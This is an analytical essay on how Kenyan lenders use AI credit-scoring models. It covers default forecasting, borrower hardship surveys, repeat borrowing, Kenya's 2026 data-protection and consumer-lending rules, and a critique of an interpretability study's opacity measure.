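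The forecast is still too low if fewer late borrowers than usual catch up on payments. For the default rate to reach 14.8%, about half of the late loans would have to default instead of 40%. The forecast can also be too high, as in India's 2020 lockdown, when most late borrowers soon resumed paying. Early arrears show that people are having trouble paying this week, but not how long it will last.

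Changes in collection also affect late-payment rates. If a lender starts sending reminders the day before loans fall due, or takes the money automatically, fewer loans will be late even if borrowers are no better off. A team needs a dated list of such changes to interpret the rates.

### Checking on borrowers as well as loans

Mwanaspoti's *Banks tap AI to spot loan defaulters before they miss payments* reports that some banks now use AI to monitor customers after approval and predict financial distress before they miss a payment. These banks are monitoring borrowers rather than the model, to prevent defaults. This could also help borrowers if the bank responds by giving them more time to pay.

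To learn whether borrowers are cutting back on food or medicine to repay, a lender has to ask them. It could phone a random sample a few weeks after their loans fall due and ask whether they skipped meals, delayed treatment, sold something or borrowed elsewhere to repay. In Gubbins and Totolo's survey, about a third of digital borrowers had done something of this kind. With 400 answers, an estimate of a third has a standard error of 2.4 percentage points, so a lender could detect a large change from one season to the next.

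Comparing the answers across score bands would also show whether the customers the model rates as safest are repaying comfortably. Borrowers may not be candid with a company they owe money to, so an independent interviewer would probably get more honest answers. Such a survey can't show that the loan caused the hardship, because people who borrow are often in difficulty already.

Researchers have done this kind of work repeatedly, but there is little sign that lenders do it routinely. Among the Nairobi teams, Moonshot's surveys and focus groups come closest, but they were meant to explain repayment.

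Repeat borrowing is easier to track because the lender already has the data. Two women might each take six 30-day loans of KSh 2,000 in a year and repay them all on time. One borrows before market days and leaves several weeks between loans. The other takes each new loan an hour after repaying the last, so she has in effect had a single loan for six months and paid KSh 900 in fees at M-Shwari's rate. A repayment model counts six successes for each. The second woman may be stuck in debt, or she may run a stall that turns over its stock every month. A lender could check whether her sales are growing, or ask her. Lenders use repeat borrowing to set limits, but the Nairobi fieldwork doesn't describe anyone using it as a warning sign.

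After a drought or flood, a lender can compare its results by region. If defaults rise from 8% to 15% in the flooded counties and from 8% to 9% elsewhere, about six points of the increase are probably due to the flood. The lender could then give those borrowers more time and mark their defaults in the training data, so that the next model doesn't rate people as unreliable because a flood hit their market. The people Mwesigwa and colleagues met described pressure to find new data, including agricultural and satellite data from government agencies. They wanted it for scoring, but lenders could also use it to identify regions where borrowers may struggle to repay, months before the repayment data arrives. The fieldwork doesn't record any team doing this.

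### Kenya's rules in 2026

Kenya's Data Protection Act of 2019 gives people the right not to be subject to a significant decision based solely on automated processing. In July 2026, the Office of the Data Protection Commissioner set out what this means for AI in its *Guidance Note on Artificial Intelligence*. It had issued a *Guidance Note for Digital Credit Providers* in 2024.

The 2026 guidance classifies credit scoring as high-risk. Lenders must assess the risks to people's data before using a model. They must also explain the main factors behind a score on request, let people ask for review by a person with the authority to change the decision, and regularly audit the results for bias. Once a model is in use, lenders must monitor it for drift, keep a register of AI-related incidents and reassess privacy risks before any material change takes effect. The bank that updates its behavioural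 models every month will have to decide each time whether the change is material.

The guidance is less clear about how much a human has to do. Lenders must ensure "meaningful human involvement" in credit decisions, but much of the detail concerns review on request. The difference matters a great deal for small loans. If ten minutes of a reviewer's time costs KSh 50, that is more than the KSh 37.50 M-Shwari charges on a loan of KSh 500. Reviewing every application would make such loans unprofitable, while reviewing only disputed refusals would cost little.

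Loan apps may have more trouble with the guidance on consent, which isn't a suitable legal basis when people must give it to get a service. This seems to apply to an app that refuses to lend unless it can read the applicant's text messages. The app could rely on its contract with the applicant instead, but only for data it needs. Shema found that airtime records alone predict repayment about as well, which would make it harder to argue that the app needs text messages.

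Explaining the main factors behind a score also makes it easier to game, as the Nairobi experiment on phone use showed. But a lender can limit the damage by anticipating how people will respond.

The guidance on monitoring doesn't specify a measure of accuracy or a threshold. A lender could report a steady Gini every month and miss the losses in the five-band example. The auditor may also be the lender's own employee.

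In July 2025 the Central Bank of Kenya (2025) released a report on its survey of AI in the banking sector. Business Daily's *Credit risk assessment tops AI use by Kenyan lenders* reports that half of the lenders had not adopted AI, and that 65% of those that had were using it for credit scoring. TechTrendsKE's *How AI Credit Risk Scoring in Kenya Is Changing Who Gets Loans* puts that share at 80% for digital lenders and 45% for commercial banks. Business Daily's *Most Kenyan banks AI-immature despite adoption, survey shows* reports that most banks could not fully explain how their models reach decisions, which makes it harder to tell customers why they were refused. The central bank was later finalising its own guidance on AI, according to Business Today's *CBK sets new tone for responsible AI*, but it doesn't appear to have issued it.

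A draft consumer protection framework from March 2026 would go further than either set of guidance. Before lending, lenders would have to use reliable information about income, expenses and debts to check that a customer can repay "without financial hardship". TechCabal's *Kenya wants lenders to prove borrowers can repay before approving loans* describes this as a major change for a market built on instant approval. *Regulators tighten grip on predatory lending practices* (Ngugi, 2026) reports that lenders would also have to offer repayment relief to borrowers in distress before seizing collateral.

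A score trained on days overdue can't show that a lender has met this standard, so the lender would need something like the hardship survey. Traders whose customers pay in cash would also find it difficult to document their income, and a strict reading of "reliable information" could exclude them from credit again.

To show why regulators are worried, TechCabal cites central bank figures with default rates above 80% for loans under KSh 1,000 and about 69% for loans of KSh 1,000 to KSh 5,000. These may be shares of loans still open. They can hardly be shares of all loans made, since a lender with 80% defaults would need to charge a 400% fee to break even. The share is higher among open loans because unpaid loans build up. Suppose a lender makes 100 thirty-day loans a month and 20 are never repaid. After eleven months it has 220 unpaid loans on its books. If it then makes 100 new ones, 69%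 of its open loans are in default, although 80% of its customers repay.

Parliament may add further oversight through the Artificial Intelligence Bill, 2026. The bill takes a risk-based approach, according to The Standard's *Inside Kenya's Artificial Intelligence Bill and the fight for accountability*.

Lenders say they want rules as well. In allAfrica's *Ai Already Decides Who Gets a Loan in Kenya* (2026), Kevin Mutiso, who chairs the digital lenders' association, argues that each lender should keep a register of its models with a named owner for each, give clear reasons for automated refusals, and offer human review on request. He also wants vendors to show lenders their error rates for different groups of customers.

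Mutiso would exempt simple, explainable scorecards from the high-risk category, arguing that heavy rules for them would slow financial inclusion without protecting anyone. A supervisor can read such a scorecard in an afternoon, but it may still be inaccurate. The shock in the five-band example would damage a three-variable scorecard as badly as a neural network, and knowing the formula wouldn't help a person the scorecard wrongly refused.

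### What outsiders can test

Outsiders can check almost none of this. *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations*, the August 2026 study that called the telecom's method portable to East Africa, ran into this problem when it tried to test whether a credit model treats some groups differently. That test requires data on repayment together with gender, education and place of residence. No public African dataset on loan defaults had these attributes, so the study instead predicts who owns a bank account in Kenya, Rwanda, Tanzania and Uganda.

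According to the study, the trade-offs between accuracy, fairness and ease of explanation are the same in both tasks. That may be true of the method, but owning an account is a poor guide to who repays, since many people without one have repaid a savings group for years. The data also contain no loans, so they can't show how a model behaves after a shock.

The model starts with an ordinary logistic regression and adds a machine-learning correction, a design that Gayler had suggested in 2006 as a way to limit how far a model can deteriorate. The study measures how explainable each prediction is by

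ρ = p / (p + c)

where p is the regression's prediction and c is the size of the correction. If ρ is below 0.7, the prediction counts as opaque. Rural people were 18 percentage points more likely than urban people to get an opaque prediction, and people with only primary education 32 points more likely than those with secondary education. There was essentially no gap between men and women.

Part of this may come from how the ratio is calculated. Suppose the correction is 0.05 for two people. If the regression gives one of them a 60% chance of having an account, her ρ is 0.92. If it gives the other a 10% chance, his ρ is 0.67, so his prediction counts as opaque. If the model instead predicted who lacks an account, his probability would be 90% and his ρ 0.95. Rural and less educated people are less likely to have accounts, so the formula tends to make their predictions look opaque. The study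 acknowledges that the ratio depends on which outcome the model predicts. A test on actual defaults could therefore give quite different gaps, even with the same people and method.

The companies hold better data. One of the Nairobi start-ups gave Mwesigwa and colleagues an anonymised dataset with over 80,000 rows and more than 260 features, but such access depends on a company's goodwill. Outsiders could do many checks without individual records. A table showing the number of loans, predicted defaults and actual defaults each month for each of five score bands would have 60 rows a year and no personal details. Anyone could use it to calculate an approximate AUC and see whether the third band had started to lose money.
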